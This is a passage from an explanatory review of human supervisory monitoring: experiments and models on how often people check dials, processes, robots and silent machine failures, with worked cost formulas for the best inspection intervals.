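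In Kvålseth's results, people's intervals again differed significantly from the optimal ones, but the size and direction of the difference varied by condition. Whether people checked too often or too seldom depended on what they were charged for and what counted as a failure in the task.

The differences were still systematic. In passive monitoring, every subject's intervals correlated significantly with the optimal ones, so each subject tended to wait longer in the conditions that called for a longer wait. The correlation doesn't show whether the intervals were the right length, since someone who always checked exactly twice as often as was optimal would still have a perfect correlation.

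When people also controlled the process, the correlation was significant in only three of eight cases. People in the other five may still have taken the conditions into account, because with few data a real relationship can easily fail a significance test. If a person contributes five pairs of intervals, for instance, the correlation has to exceed 0.88 to pass the usual 5 per cent test. Still, the contrast with passive monitoring is large enough to take seriously.

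This also fits the behavior seen in the paper mills, where machinemen often looked again before an adjustment had taken full effect. A person who controls badly also creates some of the variation they have to sample, so the best interval for an ideal controller may not be the best one for them.

### Asking before acting

José Kerstholt, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, studied a task in which delay was more obviously dangerous. In *Decision making in a dynamic task environment* (1992), people watched an athlete's continuously changing fitness level and had to step in whenever a decline had a physiological cause. Some declines were false alarms. People could pay for information about the cause, but the risk of a costly outcome grew while they enquired.

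Suppose that treating the athlete costs $10 and that one decline in five is a false alarm. Asking first reduces the average cost of treatment to $8, but adds the fee for asking. The information is therefore worth at most $2, and less if the athlete gets worse in the meantime.

*DECISION-MAKING IN A DYNAMIC SITUATION* (Kerstholt, 1995) compared people's behaviour with a mathematical model of the task. Most people asked for information before acting, although acting without it would have been more profitable and less work. They put in more effort when fitness fell faster, but contrary to the model, how much they intervened depended on how common false alarms were, not on how fast fitness fell. *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks* (Kerstholt, 1996) described this preference for getting information first as a consistent finding of research on dynamic decisions.

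This is a slightly different kind of oversampling from the one Sheridan and Rouse observed. Their subjects looked too often at a signal they had to keep predicting, whereas Kerstholt's bought a diagnosis that was unlikely to change what they should do. Straight-line extrapolation can't explain the purchase, and risk aversion explains it only if people saw an unnecessary treatment as worse than a late one. They may just have felt that they should know what was wrong before treating it.

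### Tests in worlds that stand still

In many recent experiments on costly information, the information never goes out of date. A person draws samples about a fixed question, such as which of two options is better, and then chooses. The optimal rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945, is to keep sampling until the expected value of one more sample is less than its cost (Descamps, 2021). These experiments can therefore test how people weigh the cost of information, but not whether they know when to look again.

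People also oversampled in some of these studies. The review *Active information sampling in health and disease* describes early work in which people watched a light go on or off to infer the underlying probability, and typically took more observations than an ideal observer would. One interpretation was that people are conservative, meaning that each new piece of evidence changes their beliefs less than it should, so they need more of it to become equally sure. This resembles the explanation based on poor prediction, since in both a person who gets less out of each sample has a reason to take more. After considering such studies, *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (2024) concludes that people sometimes strongly prefer accuracy, even when it leaves them much worse off.

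The same review also reports the opposite. When people draw cards from different decks to find out which is the most profitable, they tend to stop too soon. (Whether people also check reliable automation too seldom is a separate dispute, because there a look usually finds nothing.)

*Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment* reports an experiment in which the same people made both errors. Healthy participants took fewer samples when samples cost more, but they still took too many when the cost was high and too few when it was low. They adjusted too little, as the idea of a middling habit predicts. A second group, who felt that their memory or thinking was getting worse, sampled more overall than the healthy participants. They oversampled even more when samples were expensive, but were about optimal when samples were cheap, so the same amount of checking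 can be a mistake at one cost and correct at another. The experimenters interpret the group's extra sampling as a stronger reaction to uncertainty. Participants who began with more credit also responded less to the cost.

*Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* shows how a fixed habit can look like a changing bias. People saw options one after another and had to decide when to stop and take one. In most conditions they stopped earlier than an ideal observer would. This undersampling became inconsistent in sequences of 12 options or fewer when the payoff depended on the value of the chosen option rather than on whether it was among the top three. People had hardly changed how many options they looked at, but the new payoff made a long search less worthwhile, so the optimal number fell towards the number they were already sampling.

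Sheridan and Rouse's result may have arisen in the same way. Their subjects came closest to the optimum when the best interval was in the middle of the range, and checked too often when it was longer. They may have handled the middle of the range well, or it may only have been close to the interval they would have chosen anyway.

Practice can reduce these errors. Moray concluded from several reviews that people ask for too much information and use it badly, but often end up surprisingly near the optimum if they practise enough. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) reported that their participants ended up quite close to the optimal strategy when sampling was expensive. Practice takes longer for a supervisor whose best interval is a day, because they get only one attempt a day, whereas laboratory participants can repeat a task many times in an afternoon and see how each attempt turned out.

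## How should one person divide attention among several displays or machines?

A person who watches several dials can read only one at a time, so one drawback of each look is that the person may miss a problem on another dial.

John Senders, an engineering psychologist, began studying this problem in the 1950s, well before Sheridan's paper. His early theory dealt with how often a person must look at each dial and whether one person has time for all those looks, but it left out costs.

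### How many looks a dial needs

Senders started from the sampling theorem of communication engineering, which is also the basis of Attwood's rule of two samples per cycle. To reconstruct a signal whose bandwidth is W cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), an observer must sample it at least 2W times a second. If a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds, an observer who looks every ten seconds always sees it at the same point and could think it was standing still. To an observer who looks every 15 seconds, it would appear to swing once every 30 seconds.

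Suppose someone monitors four dials with bandwidths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 Hz. The observer needs to look at them 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times a second respectively, or 1.5 times a second altogether. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, estimated that a look at an instrument takes about 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes. The four dials therefore take up 60 per cent of the observer's time. Nobody can make more than 2.5 such looks a second, so a set of dials whose bandwidths add up to 1.25 Hz would take up all of the observer's time.

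The 0.4 seconds is an average, and a more exact reading takes longer. Senders's formula for this is:

Duration of a look = K × log2(A/E) + C

Here A is the typical size of the pointer's swings, E is the error the observer can accept, K is the time it takes to absorb one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes. Halving the acceptable error adds one bit to what the observer must absorb in each look. Senders and his colleagues thought 0.2 seconds per bit was reasonable for this kind of task. If C is 0.1 seconds, an observer needs 0.3 seconds a look to keep the error within half the size of the swings, and 0.5 seconds to keep it within a quarter of their size. The same four dials would then take up 45 or 75 per cent of the observer's time, respectively.

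An observer with 40 per cent of their time free can still be too busy to look at a dial when it needs checking. In the original example, the three faster dials take up 56 per cent of the observer's time. If the slowest dial needs checking at a moment unrelated to the others, there is a 56 per cent chance that the observer is busy with one of them. Senders and colleagues therefore proposed analysing attention as a queue, in which the observer looks at one dial at a time while the others wait. The longer a dial waits, the more likely the observer is to miss something.

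### Four dials, then six

In the experiment Senders published in 1964, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The dials' bandwidths (W) ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) gives the line that best fits the students' looks per second as 0.05 + 2.44W, which is fairly close to 2W.

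The agreement was partly luck, because the theory describes an observer who wants to reconstruct the whole signal, while the students only had to notice when a pointer passed its limit. As Senders and his colleagues later explained, all the pointers had swings of the same size and limits at the same distance, so a faster pointer crossed its limit proportionally more often. Otherwise, the students' looks would not have been proportional to bandwidth, since a fast pointer that never gets near its limit hardly needs watching.

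For the 1966 report, five high-school students watched six dials after about ten hours of practice. The dials' bandwidths added up to 1.2 Hz, close to the full load of 1.25 Hz. A camera filmed the students' eyes at 12 frames a second.

| Bandwidth of dial | Looks per second needed (2W) | Looks per second made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 Hz | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 Hz | 0.24 | 0.32 |
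| 0.20 Hz | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.32 Hz | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 Hz | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The students looked at the slow dials far more often than the theory required and at the fastest one somewhat less often. These results are averages from only three of the five students, because the camera ran at the wrong speed for one and a dial failed for another. Two looks in a row at the same dial appear on film as one long look, so Senders and his colleagues added an estimate of the looks they had missed. This correction matters most for the fastest dial, where the film showed only 0.49 looks a second.

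Observers may have taken extra looks at slow dials because they forgot earlier readings. The slowest dial needed a look only about every 17 seconds, and a busy observer can forget the last reading in that time. Forgetting, like drift, leaves the observer less sure where the pointer is now. Senders and his colleagues also suspected that their signals were more predictable than truly random ones, and that the swings were not exactly equal in size.

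The arithmetic of the drifting process in Sheridan's model implies that a supervisor should divide checks among such processes in proportion to the square roots of the rates at which their hourly losses grow. Suppose a supervisor can make 12 checks an hour on three steadily drifting processes, whose hourly losses grow by $1, $4 and $9 for every hour they go unchecked. Sharing the checks equally costs an average of $1.75 an hour, and so does sharing them in proportion to 1, 4 and 9. Sharing them in proportion to the square roots, with 2, 4 and 6 checks an hour, costs $1.50. Each extra check on the worst process brings a smaller gain than the one before, so at some point it does more good elsewhere.

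Senders's fastest dial had 16 times the bandwidth of his slowest, and his students looked at it 3.7 times as often. The ratio would be 16 under the 2W rule and 4 under the square-root rule. The 4 becomes about 6 for a smooth signal. The students were trying to catch crossings, not to keep an average error small, so the close match to the square-root rule does not prove that they divided their looks well. But it does mean that extra looks at slow dials are not necessarily a mistake.

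The fastest of Senders's six dials failed unexpectedly and stayed still throughout one student's ten-minute recording. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and 9 in the third, and had stopped looking by the tenth. She divided the freed time almost evenly among the other five dials, giving each about 0.2 to 0.3 extra looks a second regardless of its speed. She was right to expect nothing more from the failed dial, but in a real control room, a pointer that has stopped moving may be the one that most needs investigating.

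### The corner of the eye

Senders could not tell whether his students looked at the fast dials because they had learned which ones were fast or because something caught their eye at the time. His equipment recorded where they looked but not what the pointers were doing while they looked. Eisma and his colleagues recorded both when they repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second.

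Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials with Senders's bandwidths, and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line. Looks per second rose by 0.61 to 0.68 for every extra hertz of bandwidth, depending on how many videos the student had already seen. Senders's figure, without his correction, was 0.61, so his result held up well with many more people and much better equipment.

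Eisma and colleagues compare this slope of about 0.6 with the theoretical value of 2. This comparison understates the students' sensitivity to a dial's speed, because the eye-tracking study did not count repeated looks at the same dial either. If the theory were exactly right, applying Senders's correction in reverse would give a rise of only about 1.2 recorded looks per hertz. The students were therefore about half as sensitive as the theory requires, rather than a third. The same problem affects the comparison between Senders's own experiments. His line for four dials gives a total of about 3.1 looks a second, more than he estimated a person can make, so it probably already includes the repeated looks. If so, the slope fell from 2.44 with four dials to 1.34 with six, rather than to 0.61.

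Senders believed his theory applied only to skilled observers who had learned how each signal behaves. The 86 students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, and their results were nearly the same as his. Eisma and his colleagues concluded that the students relied mainly on what the pointers were doing at the time. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers. When a normally slow pointer happened to move quickly, it attracted about as much attention as a fast one.

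The arrangement of the dials also affected how often people looked at each one. Looks per second rose by 1.00 for each additional hertz when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen, but by only 0.44 when they were mostly in the corners. The slowest dial got 0.25 looks a second in the corner arrangement, about twice the 0.13 it got in the easier one.

Despite all this looking, the students responded to only about half of the crossings, and to 31 per cent of those on the slowest dial. These figures may overstate how many crossings they noticed. There was about one crossing a second, and a press counted if it came within half a second of one, so a random press would often have counted.

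Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested how much people depend on movement at the edge of their vision. They showed 33 students the same videos, cut to 60 seconds, under two conditions. In one, the students could see the whole screen. In the other, a computer tracked their gaze and blanked out everything beyond a circle slightly larger than one dial, so they could see a pointer only by looking straight at it. With the restricted view, the slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095, meaning the students looked at all six dials nearly equally often. They caught 31 per cent of the crossings instead of 47 per cent, and spent longer on each dial before moving to the next.

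This is a serious problem for Senders's explanation of his results. He had spaced his dials widely and used thin pointers to prevent people from reading them without looking directly at them. But in 1955 he and two colleagues had found that people could distinguish pointer positions 45 degrees apart almost perfectly, even when the dial was up to 40 degrees from where they were looking. His six dials were about 12 degrees apart. His students may well have seen the fast pointers move and then looked at them, so how often they looked at a dial would be related to its bandwidth even if they had learned nothing about bandwidth.

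The 2023 experiment leaves open whether people can learn to divide their looks according to dial speed. The students had only seven minutes in each condition, and the fast dials changed places after every video. Even so, they spent more of their time on the fast dials at the end of a minute than at the beginning. Several days of practice with one arrangement might have closed much of the gap.

Many supervisors can't rely on peripheral vision to notice changes on other displays. Moray noted in 1980 that control rooms were beginning to replace walls of instruments with screens on which the operator calls up one set of readings at a time. The operator no longer has to walk around the room, but can't see changes on a page without first opening it. He also mentioned a widely used keyboard on which a resting hand could easily press the "no scroll" key. This froze the screen without any indication,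 so an operator might think the process was very steady.

### Adding the cost of a miss

For a pilot, a crossing on one dial can be worse than a crossing on another, but the sampling theorem treats them all alike. *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling* (Carbonell, 1966) developed Senders's idea of a queue for the case of a high-performance jet, whose instruments wait in line for the pilot's attention. In the model, an instrument's urgency depends on the risk the pilot takes by not looking at it.

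Jaime Carbonell, who worked at the same research company as Senders, defined that risk as the probability that an instrument will exceed its limit multiplied by the cost if it does. The pilot looks at the instrument with the largest product. Looking resets the uncertainty about that instrument to zero, while the risks on all the others keep growing.

Suppose that exceeding the limit would cost $1,000 for altitude, $200 for airspeed and $50 for engine temperature, where the dollar amounts represent how serious each would be. If the chances of exceeding the limits are 0.5, 4 and 10 per cent, the expected costs are $5, $8 and $5, so the pilot should check the airspeed first. By the time the pilot has read it, the chance for altitude may have risen to 0.8 per cent and the chance for temperature to 11 per cent. The expected costs are now $8 and $5.50, so the pilot should check the altitude next,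 even though the temperature is much more likely to be out of bounds.

When to check a display again also depends on its last reading. If a quantity drifts so that its variance grows by 1 every minute, one last read at 1 unit below its limit has a 16 per cent chance of being over it a minute later, compared with about 0.1 per cent for one last read at 3 units below. A pilot should therefore return quickly to an instrument that was close to its limit and can leave one that was far from it for later. In Sheridan's examples with squared errors, however, the last reading made no difference to when to look next.

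In *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling*, Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968) compared the model with the eye movements of pilots flying missions in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator, and reported a good correlation. This is better evidence of how people watch real instruments than the dial experiments provide, but few researchers followed it up.

Costs also make eye movements harder to interpret. In 1950 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked while landing. They took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance, and cockpit designers later used the results to put the most-watched instruments in the middle of the panel. Moray pointed out decades later that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest. Nobody can check, because Fitts's team didn't record the readings. In Carbonell's model, a large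 cost and a large probability have the same effect on the product, so a count of looks can't show which one the pilot was responding to.

### Adding control

Carbonell's model describes how a pilot watches the instruments, but not how the pilot's use of the controls changes their readings. Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, criticized earlier models for treating the operator only as a monitor. The models also gave little useful account of instruments whose readings are related, such as altitude and vertical speed. A pilot who has just read both can predict the altitude for a while without looking at it again. Senders had tested related signals in an experiment, but Baron and Kleinman described the results as far from encouraging.

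Baron and Kleinman modeled an operator who sees every reading slightly late and with some random error. The operator combines the readings into the best estimate of what the aircraft is doing, allows for the delay, and then makes the best correction. The estimate also accounts for corrections already made, which the machineman at the paper mill had trouble doing. Baron and Kleinman then searched for the pattern of looks that minimizes a combined measure of errors and control effort.

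Two dials with the same bandwidth and the same limits may deserve different amounts of attention. Suppose an error on one soon dies away by itself, while an error on the other grows until the pilot corrects it. If the pilot checks the second dial late, the error to correct will be much larger. Extra checks of the second dial are therefore worthwhile, but only if the pilot can control what it measures, because better information alone does not reduce the error.

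The drawback is that the calculation requires a full mathematical description of the aircraft, the disturbances and the operator's limitations. Baron and Kleinman did the calculation for a simple task in which an operator tracks two quantities at once. They found that the results were broadly what one would expect from a person, which is a much weaker test than a comparison with recorded eye movements.

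### Where people look, and where they should

The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues introduced in the early 2000s, has a more modest aim. It predicts where people will look, whether or not that is the best place. The letters stand for four influences. Salience is how much something stands out, effort is how far the eyes or head must move, expectancy is how often the person expects something new there, and value is how much it matters. Expectancy corresponds to Senders's bandwidth, and value to Carbonell's cost. A simple form of the model is:

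Attraction of an area = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value

The small letters are weights. A modeller can set them all to 1, rank the areas from low to high on each influence, and use the ranks as scores. Alternatively, the modeller can choose the weights that best fit recorded eye movements.

A driver might have three places to look. If salience is left out at first, the total for each place is expectancy plus value minus effort. The road ahead has a total of 6 (3 + 3 − 0), the mirror 2 (1 + 2 − 1) and a dashboard screen 2 (2 + 1 − 1). If looking time is proportional to these totals, the driver spends 60 per cent of it on the road and 20 per cent on each of the others. If the screen then shows a bright animation that adds 2 for salience, and the traffic stays the same, the screen's total rises to 4 and its share to 33 per cent, while the road's share drops to 50 per cent.

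Eisma and his colleagues say that SEEV has widespread experimental support, and cite studies of pilots using new cockpit displays and of drivers using devices in the car. But a model with four adjustable weights can quite easily match the time people spend looking at each of a handful of areas, so a better test is whether weights fitted to one group of people or one situation also work for another. A model may also correctly predict how much time people spend looking at each area but not when they look there. For example, a driver who spends 60 per cent of the time looking at the road could still be looking at the screen when the car ahead brakes.

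The dial experiments give more direct evidence for the separate influences, because the experimenters could change them one at a time. Moving the fast dials to the corners increased the effort of checking them and made the students' looks less closely related to dial speed. In three earlier experiments, each with four dials and five people, Michael Fleetwood found that the time people spent on a dial also depended on how many points a crossing was worth, whether the dial flashed, and whether he imposed a delay before they could see it.

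But the influences overlap. As Eisma and his colleagues point out, a fast pointer has a high expectancy and is also more salient, because people notice movement. People may also assume that a fast-moving dial is important. If so, a fitted weight for expectancy will partly measure the effects of salience and value.

Value and expectancy are good reasons to look at a display, and effort is a good reason not to, as long as it reflects the time a look actually takes. Salience helps only if the things that stand out are also important. Wickens and his colleague Jason McCarley therefore advised designers to make important events stand out and to place displays that change often close together. The experiment with blocked vision supports this advice, since people did much worse when nothing could catch their eye.

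### From dials to machines

A dial needs only a look, but a machine may also need a new instruction, a correction or a rescue, and it gets worse while it waits. Researchers who study people working with robots use two quantities to describe this. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up. If all the machines are alike, the number that one person can run, called the fan-out, is:

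Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the operator can help nine others in the meantime, so one operator can handle ten robots. This is the same type of calculation as Senders's, since each robot takes up 10 per cent of the operator's time and ten make a full load.

When the machines differ, the operator can add up the percentage of time each one takes. A machine that works alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention takes up 20 per cent of the operator's time, while one that works alone for 19 minutes and then needs 1 takes up 5 per cent. By the same formula, doubling the neglect time from 9 minutes to 18 or halving the interaction time from 1 minute to 30 seconds would raise the fan-out to 19. Halving the interaction time may be cheaper, since it can be done with a better display rather than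 a better robot.

### Why ten is too many

Ten robots fit only if they need help exactly in turn. Real ones get stuck at irregular times, and some problems take longer than others. Suppose that the averages are still 9 minutes and 1 minute, but that both times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution, a common assumption in queueing theory), and that each robot signals when it needs help. The standard formula for a queue of this kind gives these results:

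| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working acceptably, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 minute | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

With ten robots, the operator is idle 17 per cent of the time, but a robot in trouble still waits two minutes on average. The operator is idle when no robot needs help, and can't use that time to help robots that get into trouble later. On a perfect schedule, nine of the ten robots would be working at any moment, instead of 7.5.

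The number of robots one person should manage therefore depends on how much harm a wait does. If a stuck robot just stands still, the tenth robot adds about half a robot's worth of work and may be worth having, while the fifteenth adds only about an eighth. If the machines are drones that can't safely wait more than a minute on average, the limit is seven.

An operator returning to a machine after some time away also has to find out where it is, what it was doing and what went wrong before giving it a useful instruction. If this takes a minute, the interaction time rises from 1 minute to 2, and the fan-out formula gives 5.5, or five whole machines. If the times are also random, the average wait stays below a minute only with three machines or fewer. Queues and the time to regain awareness together reduce the number from ten to three.

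These numbers are calculated from assumptions about the machines and the operator, not measured by watching people at work, so a real operator might do better or worse. Some operators could glance at the next machine while the current one carries out an instruction, which would shorten the queue. But after a long wait, regaining awareness may take more than the assumed minute, because more has changed and the operator has forgotten more. The other machines then wait longer, so they too take more time to understand.

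The dial experiments suggest that people may remember little from one look to the next. Eisma and his colleagues reported that participants in an earlier study could hardly remember where the pointers had been, even immediately after a trial. But a pointer's position means nothing in itself, and an operator would probably remember more about a drone on a particular mission.

When several machines are waiting, the operator also has to decide which to help first. Under Carbonell's rule, the operator would choose the one with the greatest risk, but the rule assumes a look is short. Suppose one robot is losing $4 a minute and takes 4 minutes to fix, while another is losing $3 a minute and takes 30 seconds. If the operator starts with the first, the second loses $12 while it waits. If the operator starts with the second, the first loses only $2. The better rule is to divide each machine's loss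 per minute by the time it takes to fix, and start with the highest result.

The queue calculation also assumes that the machines need help independently. Moray observed that the parts of real systems tend to be closely connected, unlike the signals psychologists use in laboratories. Seven drones in the same area may all be caught in the same storm. If they all need a minute of help at once, the last one waits six minutes, even if the average wait in a quiet week was well under a minute. The operator needs a way to make all the machines safe with a single command, because attending to them one at a time will be too slow in any order.

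A signal that a machine needs help is very useful to the operator, who would otherwise have to visit each machine to find out. With the same random neglect times, averaging 9 minutes, a robot left alone for 9 minutes has a 63 per cent chance of being below the acceptable level. To keep that chance down to 10 per cent, the operator must return within 57 seconds. If every visit takes a minute, the operator can't quite keep up with two robots.

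## How often should a system be checked for failures it does not report?

An operator can visit a robot much less often if it sends an alert when it gets stuck, but many faults trigger no alert. A filter that lets everything through, or a backup battery that no longer holds a charge, can look like a working one until somebody tests it. Engineers call such a fault a hidden failure.

The formula for the best interval between checks is nearly the same for hidden failures as for drifting inputs, even though most checks for a hidden failure find nothing and almost every look at a drifting input gives the supervisor something to correct.

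### The interval for a silent fault

Let r be the number of failures per hour, L the loss per hour while a fault goes unnoticed, and c the cost of a check. Suppose for now that a check always finds the fault, that repair is immediate, and that a failure is equally likely in any hour. A failure is then as likely to come early in an interval as late, so on average it runs for half the interval before the next check. Each failure therefore costs LT/2, and there are r of them per hour:

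Total cost per hour = c/T + rLT/2

The slope of this total is −c/T² + rL/2. Setting it to zero gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c / (rL))

If a machine fails once every 200 hours on average, an unnoticed fault costs $100 an hour, and each check costs $1, then T* is √(2 × 1 / (0.005 × 100)), or 2 hours. In 200 hours the supervisor makes 100 checks, which cost $100. About 99 of them find nothing, and one finds a fault that has been running for an hour on average, at a cost of $100. The total is $200, or $1 an hour.

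The square root appears for the same reason as in the drifting process. The chance that the machine has failed t hours after a clean check is about rt, so the expected loss rises in proportion to the time since the last check. Unlike the drifting process, which loses a little in every interval, this machine loses nothing in most intervals and a lot in a few.

A more reliable machine needs fewer checks, though not as few as its reliability might suggest:

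| Average time between failures | Best interval | Total cost per hour | Checks per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.6 hours | $3.16 | 32 |
| 200 hours | 2.0 hours | $1.00 | 100 |
| 2,000 hours | 6.3 hours | $0.32 | 316 |
| 20,000 hours | 20.0 hours | $0.10 | 1,000 |

A machine that is ten times as reliable should get about a third as many checks. A supervisor who cut the checks to a tenth, or one every 20 hours, would pay 55 cents an hour instead of 32. Even on the right schedule, a larger share of checks find nothing as the machine gets more reliable, as the last column shows, and this is awkward for the person doing the checking.

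The formula is an approximation. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Toshio Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives the exact condition for the lowest total cost up to the discovery of a failure:

e^(rT) − (1 + rT) = rc/L

Replacing e^(rT) with 1 + rT + (rT)²/2 turns the exact condition into the square-root rule. This approximation is accurate as long as T is short compared with the average time between failures. In the example, the exact interval is 12 seconds less than 2 hours. But if a check cost $5,000, the square-root rule would give 141 hours and the exact condition 127.

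When checks are this expensive, the best interval between them also depends on what happens after the repair. If the machine goes back to work and the supervisor wants the lowest long-run cost per hour, the chapter's formula gives an interval of 192 hours, leaving out the cost of repairs. The formula also shows that checking isn't worthwhile if a check costs more than $20,000, which is the value of the 200 hours a repaired machine works on average before it fails again.

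Some failures cause no loss until somebody needs the device, and then the loss comes all at once. The chapter's example is a standby generator that is broken when the power goes out. L is then the number of power cuts per hour multiplied by the cost of a power cut without the generator. Suppose a hospital's generator fails silently once in five years, the power goes out once a year, an outage without the generator costs $50,000, and a test costs $100. The best interval between tests is about 52 days, which leaves a 1.4 per cent chance that the generator is dead when the hospital needs it. If nobody wants to put a price on a hospital outage, the planner can use the chapter's other method, which is to choose an acceptable chance of the generator being dead when needed and calculate the interval from that. For a 1 per cent chance, the interval is about 36 days.

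Many faults eventually become obvious without an inspection, as when a leaking tank runs dry. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers the case in which either an inspection or a late symptom can end the loss. If every fault becomes obvious after a fixed time, checking saves money only when that time is longer than T*. In the example, where T* is 2 hours, a fault that stays hidden for 2 hours costs $200. One such fault every 200 hours costs an average of $1.00 an hour, the same as the best checking schedule.

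### When a check can miss the fault

Checks overlook faults for many reasons, some of them to do with how people look. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that one check finds a fault that is present. The first check after a failure still comes half an interval later on average. If each check has the same chance of success regardless of the ones before, it takes 1/p checks on average to find the fault, so the supervisor waits another 1/p − 1 intervals after the first. The average delay is therefore T/2 + (1/p − 1)T, or T(1/p − 1/2), and the best interval becomes:

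T* = √(c / (rL(1/p − 1/2)))

When p is 1, this is the earlier formula. When p is 0.5, the best interval in the example falls from 2 hours to about 1.15. The total cost still rises from $1.00 to $1.73 an hour, because checking more often makes up for only part of the poor detection. Keeping the 2-hour interval would cost $2.00 an hour.

It can be worth paying much more for a better check. In this example, a perfect check that costs $3 leads to the same total cost as a $1 check that misses half the faults, and the perfect check is needed only every 3.5 hours. If the $1 check caught only a tenth of the faults (p = 0.1), a perfect check would be worth up to $19.

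All this assumes that the misses are independent. Suppose instead that every check finds the same half of the possible faults and misses the other half, perhaps because the inspector looks at the motor but not at the brakes. A check still finds half of the faults present on average, but checking more often won't find the brake faults. The supervisor is in effect checking a motor that fails half as often as the whole machine, and should check it every 2.8 hours rather than every 1.15. The supervisor can't distinguish these cases from a record showing that checks catch half of all faults, and so has to find out whether a second check ever catches what the first one missed.

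In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan had published essentially the same formula for factory control charts. An inspector measures a few items at regular intervals and plots their average, and an average outside the chart's limits starts a search for the cause. In the symbols used here, Duncan's approximate best interval is:

T* = √((c + αF) / (rL(1/p − 1/2)))

The extra term covers false alarms, where α is the chance that a sample from a healthy process falls outside the limits and F is the cost of the search that follows. Without false alarms, the two formulas are identical. If one check in a hundred raises a false alarm that costs $100 to investigate, the average cost of a check rises to $2, including these investigations. With perfect detection, the best interval then lengthens from 2 hours to 2.8, and the total cost rises to $1.41 an hour. Tighter limits raise both p and α, so the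 inspector has to choose the limits and the interval together.

Two theses at Virginia Polytechnic Institute examined whether the sampling interval should vary. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) used Duncan's model to relate the interval to the current rate of disturbances, and proposed a procedure for switching the interval. *An economic evaluation of variable sampling interval Shewhart control charts for means* (1987) studied charts on which the time until the next sample depends on the result of the latest one. These charts paid off only when sampling and defective products cost similar amounts. That seems reasonable, since if one cost is far larger than the other, the inspector should presumably check either very often or very rarely, whatever the last sample showed.

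Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, reached the same factor for missed faults using reliability theory. They also showed that the first interval should be longer than the later ones, because a new machine is certainly working, while one that has passed an imperfect check still has a small chance of having already failed.

### Machines that wear out

So far we have assumed that the machine is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its thousandth, but many real machines wear out. Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan dealt with this case in 1963, in the model that most later work on checking starts from. They allowed any pattern of failure over a machine's life and looked for the schedule of checks with the lowest expected cost. For machines that wear out in the usual way, the checks get closer together as the machine ages.

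*Inspection Policies* gives the example of a machine that lasts about 443 hours on average, where one check costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure. The best time for the first check is after 206 hours, and the next four checks follow at intervals of 102, 85, 75 and 69 hours. A supervisor who applied the square-root rule to the average lifetime would check every 94 hours, which is too often at first and too seldom later.

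The drawback is that each checking time depends on the two before it, so one has to guess the first, calculate the rest, see whether the intervals come out in a sensible order, and guess again. This was hard work before fast computers, and several people looked for simpler methods. Munford and Shahani's rule is to check whenever the chance of a failure since the last check reaches a fixed level. J. B. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* assumes checks are frequent enough to be described by a number per hour that varies with the machine's age. The best number of checks per hour is √(L × r(t) / (2c)), where r(t) is the failure rate at age t. This amounts to applying the square-root rule at each age with the current failure rate.

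Using a simpler schedule instead of the optimal one adds very little to the expected cost. Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal schedule with three simpler ones for a machine that lasts 200 hours on average. Their own method, a development of Keller's, was the worst of the three in this example, but its expected cost was still within half a per cent of the optimum. They recommended using whichever method is most convenient.

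The failure rate may also be unknown, which is a larger practical difficulty. For that case, Keller gave a schedule that limits the worst possible result. A supervisor can also get a rough upper limit on the failure rate from the machine's record. If it has run for 1,000 hours without a fault, and the checks would have found one, the supervisor can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails no more often than once every 333 hours. With the costs in the main example, that limit justifies waiting 2.6 hours between checks. The true failure rate may be low enough to justify a much longer interval, but 1,000 hours without a fault are not enough to show that.

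Testing can also damage the machine. For example, starting a cold generator wears it. *Optimal Inspection Schedules for Failure Detection* models tests that each permanently raise the machine's failure rate. In that case, testing too often makes the machine less reliable and also costs more.

### Letting a signal decide

A supervisor who gets some evidence about the machine between checks can use it to decide when to make the next one, instead of following a fixed schedule. Pollock and Alden's *Machine Monitoring Using Probability Thresholds and System Operating Characteristics* considers a production machine that gives imperfect signals of its condition, such as whether the latest part looks defective. After each signal, the operator updates the probability that the machine has failed, and stops it for a proper check once that probability reaches a set threshold.

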